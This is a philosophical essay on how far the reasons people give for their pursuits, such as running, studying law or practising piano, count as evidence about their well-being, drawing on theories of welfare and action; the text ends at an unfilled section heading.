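# Stated Reasons for Pursuits as Evidence of Personal Welfare

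## What is a stated reason, and what would it have to show about a person's welfare?

A stated reason for a pursuit is the answer a person gives when asked why they keep it up. One woman says she runs most mornings "because I enjoy it". A second-year law student says he is studying law "because I'll be happy once I'm a lawyer". Another woman says she practises the piano every evening "because I'd feel guilty if I stopped". All three are sincere, and a friend who heard them would probably think the running is good for the first woman, have some doubt about whether the degree is good for the student, and worry a little about the piano player.

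Several disciplines have studied parts of the question of how far the friend should trust these impressions. Philosophers of well-being ask what it is for something to be good for a person, and philosophers of action ask what it is to do something for a reason. Psychologists have tested how well people know their own motives and predict their own feelings. The question concerns pursuits, which are activities or goals that a person keeps up over time, such as running, a degree or a friendship. A person's reason for starting a pursuit can differ from their reason for continuing it. The runner, for example, may have started because a doctor told her to but kept going for another reason.

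### What "good for a person" means

Welfare, or well-being, is what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes this from what is morally good. A gift to a development charity may be morally good and may help the people who receive it, but that leaves open whether giving it was good for the donor. *Happiness and Well-Being*, by the philosopher Chris Heathwood, makes the same point with a fictional student, Korva, who loves meat but comes to think eating it is wrong. In one future she keeps eating meat and lives contentedly among her friends. In the other she gives it up on principle, enjoys her meals less and feels less close to her friends and family, and her health suffers because she does not know how to keep the new diet healthy. Heathwood asks readers to assume that the moral case against factory-farmed meat is strong, and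 expects them to agree that the vegetarian life is morally better but worse for Korva.

Heathwood treats meaning and excellence as ways a life can be good besides well-being, and adds that mastering a difficult activity can lower a person's well-being. So the pianist may spend her evenings becoming an excellent musician, or keeping a promise to an old teacher, without benefiting much herself.

"Ultimately" distinguishes what is good in itself from what is good because of something it leads to. Heathwood tells them apart by imagining that a person gets the thing without its usual effects. Someone who wins the lottery and immediately loses all the money in a foolish investment seems no better off for having won. A law degree seems similar. If the student qualified but gained no income, interest or standing as a result, it would be hard to say what he had gained, and his own reason for pursuing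 the degree is the happiness he expects it to bring later.

Philosophers disagree about what is ultimately good for a person. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and many of them count only the wants she would have if she knew the relevant facts. Value-fulfilment theorists give what she cares about priority over what she happens to crave. In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, Raibley (2010) holds that she does well by realising her own values and having the capacities to keep doing so. Life-satisfaction theorists hold that her well-being depends on her overall judgement of how her life is going. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for her even if she neither wants nor enjoys them.

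The differences between these theories matter less for some people than for others. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) observes that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well according to every plausible theory. The theories could easily differ about the pianist, who cites only guilt as a reason.

### Reasons that move, explain and justify

The word "reason" also has more than one meaning. A motivating reason is the consideration that moves a person to act. A justifying reason, which philosophers usually call a normative reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moves anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) entry illustrates the difference with a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour. A corrupt minister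 might bring in the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she told the press that she did it for the children, her stated reason would justify the tax but would not be what moved her.

A reason can explain an action without motivating or justifying it. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he is jealous and falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. His jealousy and his belief both explain the killing, but from his point of view he is moved by the infidelity itself, which never happened. Nothing justifies what he does. The same distinctions apply to the runner. Her sister's enthusiasm may explain why she started running, enjoyment may motivate her now, and a benefit to her heart that she never thinks about may count in favour of her continuing.

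For a question about welfare, the justifying reasons that matter are those that concern the person's own good. Suppose a runner says she runs "because I enjoy it", and a friend concludes that running is good for her. That conclusion takes more inferences than it seems to. The friend has to infer what moves her from what she says, then what running gives her, and then whether that is worth having.

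### Accuracy, delivery and value

The inference from a stated reason to a person's welfare depends on three conditions: the stated reason is the motivating one (accuracy), the pursuit brings what the reason names (delivery), and what the reason names is good for the person (value). Any of these can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose the runner does enjoy running and enjoyment is good for her, but she gets out of bed to run because she thinks her training partner would be hurt if she stopped. Delivery and value hold, but accuracy fails because enjoyment, her stated reason, isn't what motivates her. She need not be lying, since a person can see two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who vacuums early in the morning, aware both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate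 neighbour. Either thought might motivate the person, or both might, in which case a report that cites only one is accurate but incomplete. A deeper worry comes from experiments in which people cite the merits of an item when its position on the table seems to have swayed their choice. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry leaves open whether such findings reveal the motivating reason or only explain why a consideration appealed to the chooser.

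Like Othello, the law student knows what moves him but is mistaken about the world. He studies because he expects to become happy, and happiness would be good for him, but after he qualifies he is no happier than before. His stated reason is accurate and names something of value, but the pursuit does not deliver it. He also hasn't said whether by "happy" he means a passing mood or a settled contentment with his life, and a legal career might bring one without the other. According to the Happier Lives Institute, a high income makes more difference to how satisfied people are with their lives than to how they feel from moment to moment.

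The pianist is a harder case. She is right about her motive, and an hour at the keyboard does keep the guilt away, so accuracy and delivery hold. Being free of guilt seems modestly good for her on any given evening, because it prevents something bad. But she feels the guilt only because of her commitment. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an addictive drug, free and always available, that gives no pleasure and leaves the user suffering on any morning she goes without it. Each dose spares her some suffering, yet few people think that taking up the drug would improve a life. Similarly, if practice gives the pianist only relief, without music she loves or a skill she is glad to have, the pursuit as a whole seems to lack value, even though each evening's practice seems to do her some good. A hedonist can reply that the guilt might last for years after she quit, which would make the relief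 worth a good deal. That reply seems fair, but it depends on how long the guilt would last, which we can't tell from her stated reason.

Any of these failures could occur with any of these people. The student may be studying because his father expects it. The pianist may practise nightly and still feel guilty for not practising enough. If the runner regards her enjoyment as a mere chemical high and rather despises it, a theory like Raibley's gives it little weight.

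### Why the conditions do not settle whether the pursuit is good

Three fairly safe steps can make a shaky chain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each condition holds with probability 0.8 given the ones before it. There is then a 0.8 chance that enjoyment is what moves the runner; if it is, a 0.8 chance that running brings her enjoyment; and if it does, a 0.8 chance that the enjoyment is good for her. The probability that all three conditions hold is

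0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 0.51, hardly better than a coin toss.

The figure of 0.51 is only a lower bound on the chance that running benefits her in some respect, and the actual chance could be far higher. Running may benefit her in ways she never mentions, through her health, her sleep or the friend she meets at the corner. It may also benefit her in the way she does mention even when accuracy fails, as it did in the case of the training partner, because enjoyment can do a person good without being what moves her.

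Running could meet all three conditions and still be bad for her on balance, for example if it is wrecking her knees. It could also be good for her even if a condition fails. Suppose the probability that running is good for her on balance is 0.9 if all three conditions hold and 0.6 if at least one fails. The overall probability is then (0.9 × 0.512) + (0.6 × 0.488), or about 0.75. These numbers are also invented, but they show that someone could consistently put the probability of all three conditions holding at 0.51 and still think that running is probably good for her.

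### What makes a report evidence

A report can be evidence for a claim without being infallible. It only has to be more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false. So the fact that reports can go wrong in all these ways doesn't justify ignoring what people say about their pursuits.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose 60 per cent of the people for whom running is good would say "because I enjoy it" when asked why they run, and 20 per cent of the people for whom it is not good would say the same. The ratio is 3, so hearing the answer should triple a listener's odds that running is good for the speaker. The answer is useful evidence even though many people in this example give it when running does them no good. Infallible evidence is the extreme case. As Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring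 the Strength of Evidence* explains, the ratio grows without limit as the chance of seeing the evidence when the claim is false approaches zero.

A ratio of 1 means that the report is not evidence either way, which can happen even when most such reports are true. Suppose that nine in ten runners say "I enjoy it" whether or not running is good for them. Most of them may well enjoy it, but a listener who hears one of them say so learns nothing about whether running is good for that runner. A ratio below 1 means that the report is evidence against the claim. The pianist's answer might be an example, if people whose pursuits do them little good cite guilt more often than others do, but this would have to be checked by observation.

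The ratio also depends on which claim the listener is considering. "Because I enjoy it" is presumably stronger evidence that the runner enjoys running than that running is good for her, because the second claim goes further beyond what she said.

The law of likelihood says that data support whichever hypothesis makes them more probable. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) attacks it as an account of what evidence is, and points out that people who use it tend to confine it to simple statistical hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to each possible result. "Running is good for her" assigns no such probabilities. No theory of welfare fixes how often people will say they enjoy the pursuits that are good for them, so any figure has to come from studies of what people say and how they fare, or failing those, from judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's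 *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, where people disagree about the likelihoods, the law still applies to each person's own assessment of them. Two listeners can therefore reasonably give the runner's statement different weight if one of them thinks that runners say such things far too easily.

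## When people explain a pursuit, are they talking about their own good?

When the runner says "because I enjoy it", she may mean that running is good for her, or only that it is pleasant. To tell which, her friend needs to understand what people are doing when they answer "why?". The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave an account of this in *Intention* (1957), which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) calls the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action.

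### Where the "why?" questions stop

If a man says he wants some string, a listener can ask why. He might answer that he wants to tie up a present. The listener can keep asking why until the man presents something as desirable in itself. Anscombe called this final answer a desirability characterization. *Is Pleasure a Good?* (2022), which uses the string example, gives "X is pleasant" as a clear case, since it seems silly to ask people why they want what is pleasant.

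Some answers prompt further questions. Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, not for any purpose but just because he wants it. *Guise of the Good* (Tenenbaum, 2013) quotes the passage, in which she expects a listener to try to find out what is desirable about the mud. If the man replies that anything can be an object of desire and he merely happens to want this, she calls the reply "fair nonsense". *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) reports that she also held that the good a person has in mind must really be one of the many forms of good, although he may be wrong that the thing he wants has it.

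The law student's answer easily meets this standard. Happiness is a form of good, so the answer makes sense of his studying even if a legal career would leave him miserable. The pianist's friend may still ask why she would feel guilty, and the pianist may then mention a promise to her old teacher. In Anscombe's sense, an answer can make a pursuit intelligible even if the person never gets what they hope for from it.

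Even "it's pleasant" may leave something unexplained. In *Pleasure as a Reason for Action*, MacIntyre (1965) writes that he could list a dozen things that would give him pleasure right then. He had the time and money for them and no strong reason to abstain, yet he did not rush to open a Guinness. He wondered why he didn't want these pleasures. If that question made sense, he thought, it was hard to see why it should always be silly to ask someone why he does want pleasure. The runner presumably has other pleasures available at six in the morning, including staying in bed. Her enjoyment makes sense of her running, but it doesn't fully explain why she chooses running over those other pleasures.

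### Acting for what seems good

Many philosophers conclude from cases like the saucer of mud that a person sees whatever she wants or pursues as good in some way. The traditional phrase is that she wants it "under the guise of the good". The main argument, as Tenenbaum presents it, is that explaining an intentional action means showing what the agent saw as good about it. Without that, the action looks more like a twitch than something she did for a reason. Defenders also cite a man who counts blades of grass and another who is simply disposed to turn on radios.

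If the thesis is right, every accurate stated reason points to something the speaker sees as good. The philosopher Michael Stocker attacked it in 1979, mainly with counterexamples of perversity, depression and accidie, a kind of listlessness. Someone who wants a thing because it is bad counts against the thesis itself, but a depressed man who sees the good of getting up and stays in bed counts only against the converse claim, that seeing something as good always moves us.

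Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, develops the case of perversity by comparing desire with belief. A person who fantasizes that she has won a prize pictures it as true, but the fantasy gives her no grounds for any conclusion because she isn't trying to get the truth right, as she would be if she believed it. A person who desires something likewise pictures it as something to be brought about, but Velleman argues that she need not be trying to get right whether it ought to be. He grants that desire responds to what is attainable, since a person can wish for the impossible but can't desire it. He still concludes that desiring something doesn't amount to judging it good, just as fantasizing about something doesn't amount to judging it true.

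He then argues that reasons can be perverse too. A man in deep despair smashes crockery partly because the act strikes him as utterly worthless. He isn't doing it to feel better, and he wouldn't do it if it seemed good even for someone in his state.

Defenders reply that wanting something is more like having it look good to you than like believing it is good. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. Similarly, smashing a racket into a winning opponent may look attractive to a squash player who sees no value in it. This reply works well for passing urges but less well for the man in despair, who seems to act because of his low opinion of the act, not despite it.

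The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that people often act on considerations that are not good reasons, and asks why someone couldn't believe this of himself while acting. Tenenbaum answers that some things can be true of a person that he can't coherently believe about himself, such as "It is raining and I don't believe it is." Tenenbaum thinks the two sides' examples alone lead to a stalemate. Some defenders have retreated to the claim that people normally act for what they see as good.

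For pursuits, that weaker claim seems to be enough. Unlike someone smashing plates, people with a pursuit keep it up for months or years and can usually tell a friend what they see in it. There are probably exceptions. A man might work punishing hours because he sincerely thinks he deserves no better, and a friend who heard that reason would be right to worry.

But even the strongest version of the thesis is about what a person sees as good, which may not be what she sees as good for herself. Someone who spends her weekends restoring a church may think the building beautiful and never ask what she gets out of it. Joseph Butler and John Stuart Mill disagreed about whether people ever want anything except as part of their own happiness, and Anscombe's account doesn't settle that. Her account requires only one of the many forms of good, whereas the value condition requires something good for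 the speaker.

### Scanlon on why people rarely need the idea of their own well-being

Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, thinks we misdescribe how people reason about their own lives if we assume that the runner's own well-being underlies the reason she gives. The assumption is natural, since she cites enjoyment and might add, if pressed, that enjoyment makes her life better. Scanlon opposes the view that a single notion of well-being guides a person's own decisions, determines what friends and parents should promote for her, and measures her interests in moral argument. On that view, her well-being matters to her friends because it matters first to her.

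Scanlon looks for two signs that the concept of well-being matters to a person. The concept might help explain why she values the particular things that contribute to her well-being, or she might care whether something counts as a contribution to it.

He finds little sign that well-being plays the explanatory role. If someone asks why he listens to music, he may say that he enjoys it. If they ask why that is a reason, he could reply that a life with enjoyment is better, a reply that "would not be false, but it would be rather strange". He works hard at philosophy because he finds it worthwhile, or enjoys it, or longs for the thrill of success, and he thinks it empty to add that these things make his life better. He concludes that well-being is an inclusive good, made up of things that are good in their own right and not because they contribute to it.

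The boundary does not seem to matter much either. Scanlon argues that giving up comfort for a relative and giving it up for one's own later health both feel like sacrifices when a person makes them, because in both cases she gives up something appealing now for something she judges more important. He is replying to the view that only the first is a real sacrifice and the second is a mere exchange. Someone who cares about her friends also does not need to work out how much she benefits from helping them.

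Scanlon thinks that considering your own well-being doesn't help much even with a large decision like choosing a career, where you could surely ask which option would give you the best life. In his view, success in worthwhile aims is a large part of well-being, and a person choosing a career hasn't settled his aims yet. A student deciding between law and nursing could compare the hours, the pay and how interesting the work is. Knowing that his life would go better if he succeeded at whichever he chose would not help him much.

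When people say "it's good for me", they are often talking about vegetables or an early night, and mostly mean their health. The law student's "I'll be happy" comes closer to a claim about his welfare, though Scanlon could treat happiness as one more particular good the student wants.

### Why a helper asks a different question

Scanlon compares his own reasons for wanting things with those of a benefactor, meaning anyone who wants to do him good. He wants relief from pain because it will benefit him, and the benefactor wants it for the same reason. He wants his parents to be safe for their sake, but a benefactor who protects them for Scanlon's sake does it because it benefits Scanlon, or at least because Scanlon wants it. He might also campaign to save Venice for reasons that have nothing to do with himself. A benefactor might contribute to the campaign so that Scanlon will succeed, but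 Scanlon hopes this reason is not crucial to his own motivation.

The runner names something that makes running worth doing, but her friend wants to know how her life with running compares with how it would go without it. She could explain fully and truthfully why she runs without having considered that comparison, so if he treats her answer as her verdict on it, he credits her with a judgement she may never have made.

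Her answer still helps her friend. Scanlon holds that success in a worthwhile aim makes a person's life better even if she adopted the aim for the sake of other people or of Venice. A reason that isn't about the speaker can therefore be evidence about her good, because it reveals one of her aims. Her friend then has to judge whether the aim is worthwhile and whether she is likely to achieve it.

Scanlon also doubts that benefactors should care only about well-being. He imagines that he has good reason to become an artist or a labour organizer, although this may leave him worse off overall, and that he needs help from friends or family. He thinks they may have reason to help, depending on whether they are friends, lovers or parents. If he is right, a friend should sometimes support a pursuit that the friend thinks is bad for the person pursuing it.

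### Does well-being work in the background?

Rodogno (2007), in *On the Importance of Well-being*, accepts that well-being is an inclusive good but denies that people therefore have little use for the concept. A person can want enjoyment both for its own sake and for the sake of her well-being. Rodogno thinks the concept usually stays implicit because people rely on settled beliefs about what is good for them, and that it becomes explicit when something gives them cause for doubt.

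In Rodogno's main example, someone plans to go to the cinema because she enjoys it, but stays at home when a friend tells her that the cinema has received credible bomb threats. Rodogno says that the idea of her well-being justifies her decision. Scanlon could answer that she just doesn't want to be killed or maimed. Rodogno anticipates this and argues that staying alive is not desirable in itself, since for some people in agony it may be worse than dying. Something else must therefore make it desirable for her. That seems right, but it could be the films, friends and dinners that she would miss. The example doesn't show that she also needs an idea of her well-being as a whole.

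His example of the exacting friends is more convincing. One friend keeps making heavy demands, and another unloads his problems and never asks a question in return. Most people would at some point wonder whether such a friendship was good for them. That question is about their own well-being, and their answer affects what they do. Rodogno adds the example of a medical researcher who imagines how fulfilled or bitter she would be if she put her career before her family, or the reverse. Scanlon could say that both people are weighing particular goods, such as rest or companionship, but he would have to explain why they so naturally ask what is good for them.

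Rodogno also presents Scanlon with a dilemma. The parts of well-being can conflict, so something must regulate how a person pursues them. If her well-being does this, the concept matters to her after all. If something else does, Rodogno sees little reason to call them parts of her well-being. This seems too quick, because a person can weigh an evening's rest against a friend's birthday by thinking about the rest and the friend, and both may belong to her well-being even if she doesn't think of them that way.

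The reply is least persuasive about Michelangelo. Rodogno imagines him choosing between a life of great art with little ease and a pleasant life with no great art. The pleasant life is better for him, and morality doesn't bear on the choice. Rodogno holds that Michelangelo could not have most reason to choose the art. Many people would disagree, and Scanlon's example of the artist supports their view.

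People seem to consider their well-being mainly when something makes them doubt that a pursuit is good for them. This affects how much a friend can learn from the runner's answer. If she says "I enjoy it" a week after a doctor has warned her about her knees, she has probably considered whether running is good for her and thinks the enjoyment is worth the risk. Someone who has never had knee pain could say the same without having made that judgement.

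### Sorting reasons by what they cite

Stated reasons also differ in how directly they bear on the speaker's own good.

| What the speaker cites | Example | What a friend can infer about the speaker's own good |
|---|---|---|
| Her own enjoyment | "I enjoy it" | She benefits if she does enjoy it and enjoyment is good for her |
| Her own success | "I want to run a marathon" | She benefits if the aim is worthwhile and she achieves it |
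| Another person's good | "It helps my brother" | Little, unless his good affects hers |
| Duty | "I promised" | Little directly, and perhaps that she expects a cost |
| The worth of the thing | "The old church deserves saving" | Little, unless success in worthwhile aims is good for her |

The pianist's answer belongs in more than one row. She says she wants to avoid feeling guilty, but people generally feel guilty about doing things they think they ought not to do, so she may also believe she has a duty to practise.

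In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) distinguished sympathy from commitment, which helps in interpreting reasons that cite other people or duty. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, compared both with narrow self-interest, in which a person aims to maximize a welfare that depends only on goods she enjoys herself. With sympathy, her welfare also depends on how other people fare. With commitment, she acts for a reason other than her own welfare and may knowingly choose what is worse for her.

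Suppose two sisters visit their father in a care home every Sunday. One comes away cheerful because he was cheerful, while the other finds the visits miserable and goes because she thinks a daughter should. Both sincerely tell their friends "I do it for Dad", but only the first seems to gain from going. A friend couldn't tell from those words alone whether the sister who said them benefits from the visits.

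If the second sister says "I go because I ought to", her friend has some evidence that she does not benefit from going. People usually mention enjoyment when they enjoy something, and they tend to appeal to duty when they would rather be elsewhere. Heathwood's Korva likewise gives up meat out of sincere principle and is worse off for it.

This evidence isn't conclusive. An act counts as one of commitment because of the reason behind it, so an act that someone does purely from duty may still turn out well for her. Scanlon would add that the second sister succeeds in something worthwhile every Sunday, and that this makes her life better in one respect even if it makes her weekends worse. In a later paper, *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality*, Sen argues that people can also follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even unselfish ones. If the second sister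 is simply following a rule, her visits may not achieve any goal of her own. Scanlon would probably say that they do, because he counts living up to one's values among a person's aims.

### Do people choose what they think would make them happier?

The philosophers' examples show that people can pursue things for reasons other than their own happiness, but not how often they do. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues looked for such cases in a survey. They gave respondents pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which they expected to give them more subjective well-being, meaning happiness or satisfaction. One pair was a job paying $80,000 a year that left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and an otherwise similar job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and less sleep.

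People usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, but there were systematic reversals, in which they said they would choose the other. Other considerations also helped to predict their choices, even after controlling for the happiness they expected for themselves. These included the sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family happiness they expected from each option. Roughly, if two people expected the same happiness from a job, the one who expected more purpose from it was more likely to choose it.

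People seldom explain their choices by citing their overall well-being, but they often choose what they expect to make them happier, which helps the runner's friend. However, these choices were hypothetical, and people asked in one survey both what they would choose and what would make them happier may try to make their answers match. They may also be wrong about what will make them happier.

The reversals are harder to interpret. They might be mistakes, but UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that researchers have misread what people want. It reports the team's finding that even very informed and intelligent people don't always put happiness first. A reversal doesn't have to sacrifice the person's welfare, either. On many theories, purpose and control over one's life are good for a person, whereas a family's happiness is first of all good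 for the family. Someone who took the $140,000 job for the sense of purpose may therefore have chosen what was best for her, even if she expected to be less happy. But someone who took it to pay for his children's education may have been acting from commitment.

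## What does each theory of welfare make of the reasons people give?

Two friends could agree that the runner enjoys running, that the law student expects to be happy and that the pianist dreads the guilt, yet disagree about how well the three are doing because they hold different theories of welfare. A listener's theory also affects which of the three conditions she needs to check. On some theories, she needs very little beyond a report of enjoyment to judge how well someone is doing, while on others she needs much more.

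### Enjoyment as the good itself

If the runner does enjoy running, a hedonist will say that she has named something good for her in itself, so the value condition holds automatically. It hardly matters whether her stated reason is accurate, because a hedonist counts her pleasure the same even if she gets up for her training partner's sake. But her statement leaves out how much pleasure she gets, which depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. Half an hour of mild enjoyment may not make up for an afternoon of sore knees, or for the lost comfort of a warm bed.

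How to interpret the runner's report of enjoyment depends on what enjoyment is. On one view, it is a distinctive pleasant feeling. Heathwood objects that no single feeling seems common to biting into a cold plum, having a foot massage and solving a crossword clue. He thinks a person enjoys an experience when she has a favourable attitude to it while having it, which would explain how an olive can taste the same to two people when only one of them enjoys it. He also suggests that being pleased that something is so amounts to wanting it to be so while believing that it is. If he is right, the runner is also reporting that she is getting something she wants, and hedonists and desire theorists have little to disagree about in her case.

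If the law student means pleasure by "happiness", his statement is about later pleasure. A hedonist who believed his forecast would still want to know how pleasant or unpleasant the studying is, which the student doesn't mention. The pianist mentions only a pain she avoids.

Enjoyment can also rest on a mistake. Heathwood discusses a businessman who enjoys what he believes to be his family's love, his firm's success and his good standing in the town, and dies happy. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children only pretended to love him, his partner was embezzling from the firm and the town pitied him. A hedonist has to say that the man's life went as well for him as it would have if his beliefs had been true. Many philosophers disagree. Heathwood is undecided, because he thinks the man's life clearly lacks love and respect but is less sure that it lacks well-being. The example matters more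 for friendships and careers than for running, since little of the runner's pleasure depends on beliefs that could be false.

### What people want and what they merely choose

For a desire theorist, a stated reason helps distinguish what a person wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, reports that many desire theorists count only the first kind of desire, since getting something we want merely as a means seems at best good as a means. The law student presents his degree as a means to happiness, so on this view qualifying does not benefit him if no happiness follows. Had he said "I've always wanted to be a lawyer", qualifying might be good for him in itself.

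Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, doubts that only the things a person wants for their own sake count towards welfare. He imagines a father who badly wants to see A's on his son's report card. When the A's arrive, this seems good for the father, even if he wants them only for what they might lead to. Heathwood holds instead that a desire counts towards welfare only if its object genuinely attracts the person. He distinguishes this from the behavioural sense of "want", in which a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, so anyone who does something voluntarily wanted to do it. The two senses differ in an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who was sitting indoors longing for a country walk when a note arrived from a depressed acquaintance. Gosling went to see the acquaintance with a sinking heart, and would have said afterwards that he hadn't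 wanted to go at all.

The pianist practises voluntarily, so in the behavioural sense she wants to. But if the evenings at the keyboard don't appeal to her, then on Heathwood's view she gains nothing merely from doing what she chose. Guilt complicates this. In Heathwood's example, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you let your friend have it because that seems selfless. Normally you have acted against your own interest. But if you would have felt guilty eating it, you would have been repelled by what you had done, and that aversion is as genuine as the craving. With enough guilt, giving up the slice can be better for you. Practising may likewise spare the pianist something she is truly averse to. Her answer shows that she is averse to stopping, but not whether playing appeals to her.

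Heathwood's example of a smoker applies to the law student. The smoker gives up cigarettes and spends a month craving them. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke, yet he would call it a rough month that he never wants to repeat. If he died at the end of it from an unrelated aneurysm, he would have been better off if he had kept smoking. Similarly, a student who endures contract law for the sake of a later benefit is not doing well now just because he chose to be there. Whether the choice is good for him depends on what comes later. People who love their studies would probably mention it, so its absence from his answer may even be weak evidence that he is not doing very well now.

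His wants may also change before he qualifies. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday and then, as the day approaches, becoming strongly averse to it. He thinks most people would say that staying on the ground is in his interest, provided he won't regret it. If the student chose law at eighteen and still gives the reason he gave then, his friend has good reason to ask whether he would choose it again.

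Heathwood illustrates the case for counting only informed desires with Audie, a thirsty hiker who drinks from a stream without knowing it contains parasites, and is ill for weeks. She got what she wanted, but she wouldn't have wanted it if she had known about the parasites. On the informed-desire theory, the student's reason is useful because it reveals the belief his desire depends on. If he learned that qualifying would leave him no happier, he might stop wanting to be a lawyer. The runner's desire seems less likely to change with more information, since she already knows what running is like.

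Heathwood rejects the informed version. He might love sea urchin, James Joyce and opera if he knew everything, but he actually prefers french fries, Tarantino and baseball, and sitting through an opera that left him cold would not improve his life. He also thinks his simpler theory gives the right verdict about Audie. On that theory, quenching her thirst was good for her in itself but bad for her overall, because it led to weeks of things she hated. A friend of the law student can probably ignore this dispute, because on both views it matters whether the student would still want the degree if he knew more. On the informed version, the answer settles whether getting the degree is good for him, while on Heathwood's theory it helps to predict how much frustration he will face.

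Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, makes the ability to give a reason part of his theory of welfare. He holds that satisfying a desire contributes to a person's welfare if and only if she could, if asked, describe its object in a way that lets other people see what appeals to her. This applies Anscombe's idea of a desirability characterization to welfare. A woman who wants to watch the sunset meets this condition if she says that the colours are gorgeous. If she says only that she was brought up to watch it and now does so out of habit, Bruckner would press her further, and if she could add nothing, he would conclude that watching it does her no good. The runner and the student easily meet the condition. The pianist has said what would be bad about stopping but not what is good about playing, so Bruckner would presumably press her too.

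*Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* offers a simpler account, on which a desire counts if something about its object attracts the person. This seems better, because a man who has fished every Sunday for thirty years may love it but be unable to say why. Bruckner's view would imply that fishing doesn't benefit him. On the simpler account, his silence is only evidence that it doesn't, and rather weak evidence if he finds it hard to say why he likes anything.

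### Reasons that express a person's values

Raibley thinks desire theorists focus on the wrong attitude, and looks instead to a person's values and the capacities that let her realise them. A diner may have a surprisingly intense desire for the waiter to bring ketchup, an enraged driver may badly want revenge on the driver in front, and compulsive hand-washers want to wash their hands. Getting these things doesn't seem to benefit people in proportion to how strongly they want them.

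A stated reason can therefore count in a pursuit's favour by expressing one of the person's values, as "the old church deserves saving" does, or by showing that the pursuit maintains her capacities. Enjoyment counts only if it is similarly connected to her values or capacities. In *Happiness is not Well-Being*, Raibley (2011) argues that happiness benefits a person directly only if she values it, if it is itself a way of valuing something, or if it supports her disposition to realise her values. The runner probably meets at least one of these conditions, since most people are glad to enjoy their exercise, and a good mood at breakfast may help her with everything else she cares about that day. But her friend would need to know more than that she enjoys running to tell whether she does.

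On this theory, it matters which kind of happiness the law student expects. Raibley distinguishes feeling happy at a particular time from a more lasting emotional condition that involves being calm, engaged and at home in one's life, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Haybron. A tennis player who has just beaten an old rival may feel happy at that moment but be worried and guilt-ridden off the court. Raibley cites a study in which the most popular answers to "What is happiness for you?" fell into two groups resembling these kinds, one about harmony and inner peace and the other about joy and passing pleasures. The lasting kind seems more likely to help a lawyer live by his values, since he would still have it on the days when he loses.

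Valerie Tiberius, in *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), holds that to value something fully is to want it, respond to it emotionally and judge that it matters, with these attitudes supporting one another. The guilt in the pianist's answer may show that she values music, or loyalty to her old teacher, since people rarely feel guilty about dropping something that means nothing to them. It may also be left over from a parent's standard that she no longer accepts. Even if the value is her own, her judgement that she ought to practise seems to get little support from her other feelings. She might do better to find a way of playing that she likes, such as playing with other people.

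Theories of this kind seem to handle small pleasures less well. Heathwood observes that if watching two puppies play fills someone with joy for a few minutes, we can know it made her day better without knowing how it relates to her values. He mentions that these theories could be repaired by counting pleasure as a separate good alongside the fulfilment of values. "I just enjoy it" would then be evidence that running is good for the runner, whatever her values are.

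### Goods that don't depend on the reason

*The Elements of Well-Being* gives a typical objective list: pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. On such a theory, the friend mainly has to find out what a pursuit contains, and the person's reason for it is only one clue. If the pianist is becoming a fine musician, that may be an achievement and benefit her, even though she cites only guilt. The student may be gaining knowledge that he never mentions. The runner's reason happens to name an item on the list. Because autonomy is also on the list, some reasons bear on welfare directly. "My father would never forgive me" suggests that a student lacks autonomy, however successful he is in court.

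Heathwood tests these theories with the example of Henry, who reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life. He dutifully learns a great deal about insects, but he doesn't care about having the knowledge, he never will, and it has no practical use. Heathwood expects most readers to judge that Henry has not benefited. If they are right, the pianist's achievement does her no good either, unless some part of her welcomes it.

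Kagan's *Well-being as enjoying the good* (2009) explores the view that people are well off when they take pleasure in having things that are objectively good. The pleasure has to be connected to the good in the right way, which involves believing that the thing is good. How much a person benefits depends on how much pleasure she takes, how valuable the thing is and how fully she has it. A report of enjoyment is therefore only half of the evidence. The runner's friend would also have to ask what she enjoys about running and judge whether it is worth having. The runner would presumably benefit from enjoying her own stamina but not from enjoying the humiliation of a slower neighbour. The pianist may have a real good but take no pleasure in it. The view implies that she would start to benefit if she came to love the music, even if her playing didn't improve.

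This approach handles Henry's case well, since he takes no pleasure in what he knows. But it requires the friend to have a view about which things are good, and when friends disagree about that, the runner's testimony can't settle the disagreement.

### When contentment comes from having little

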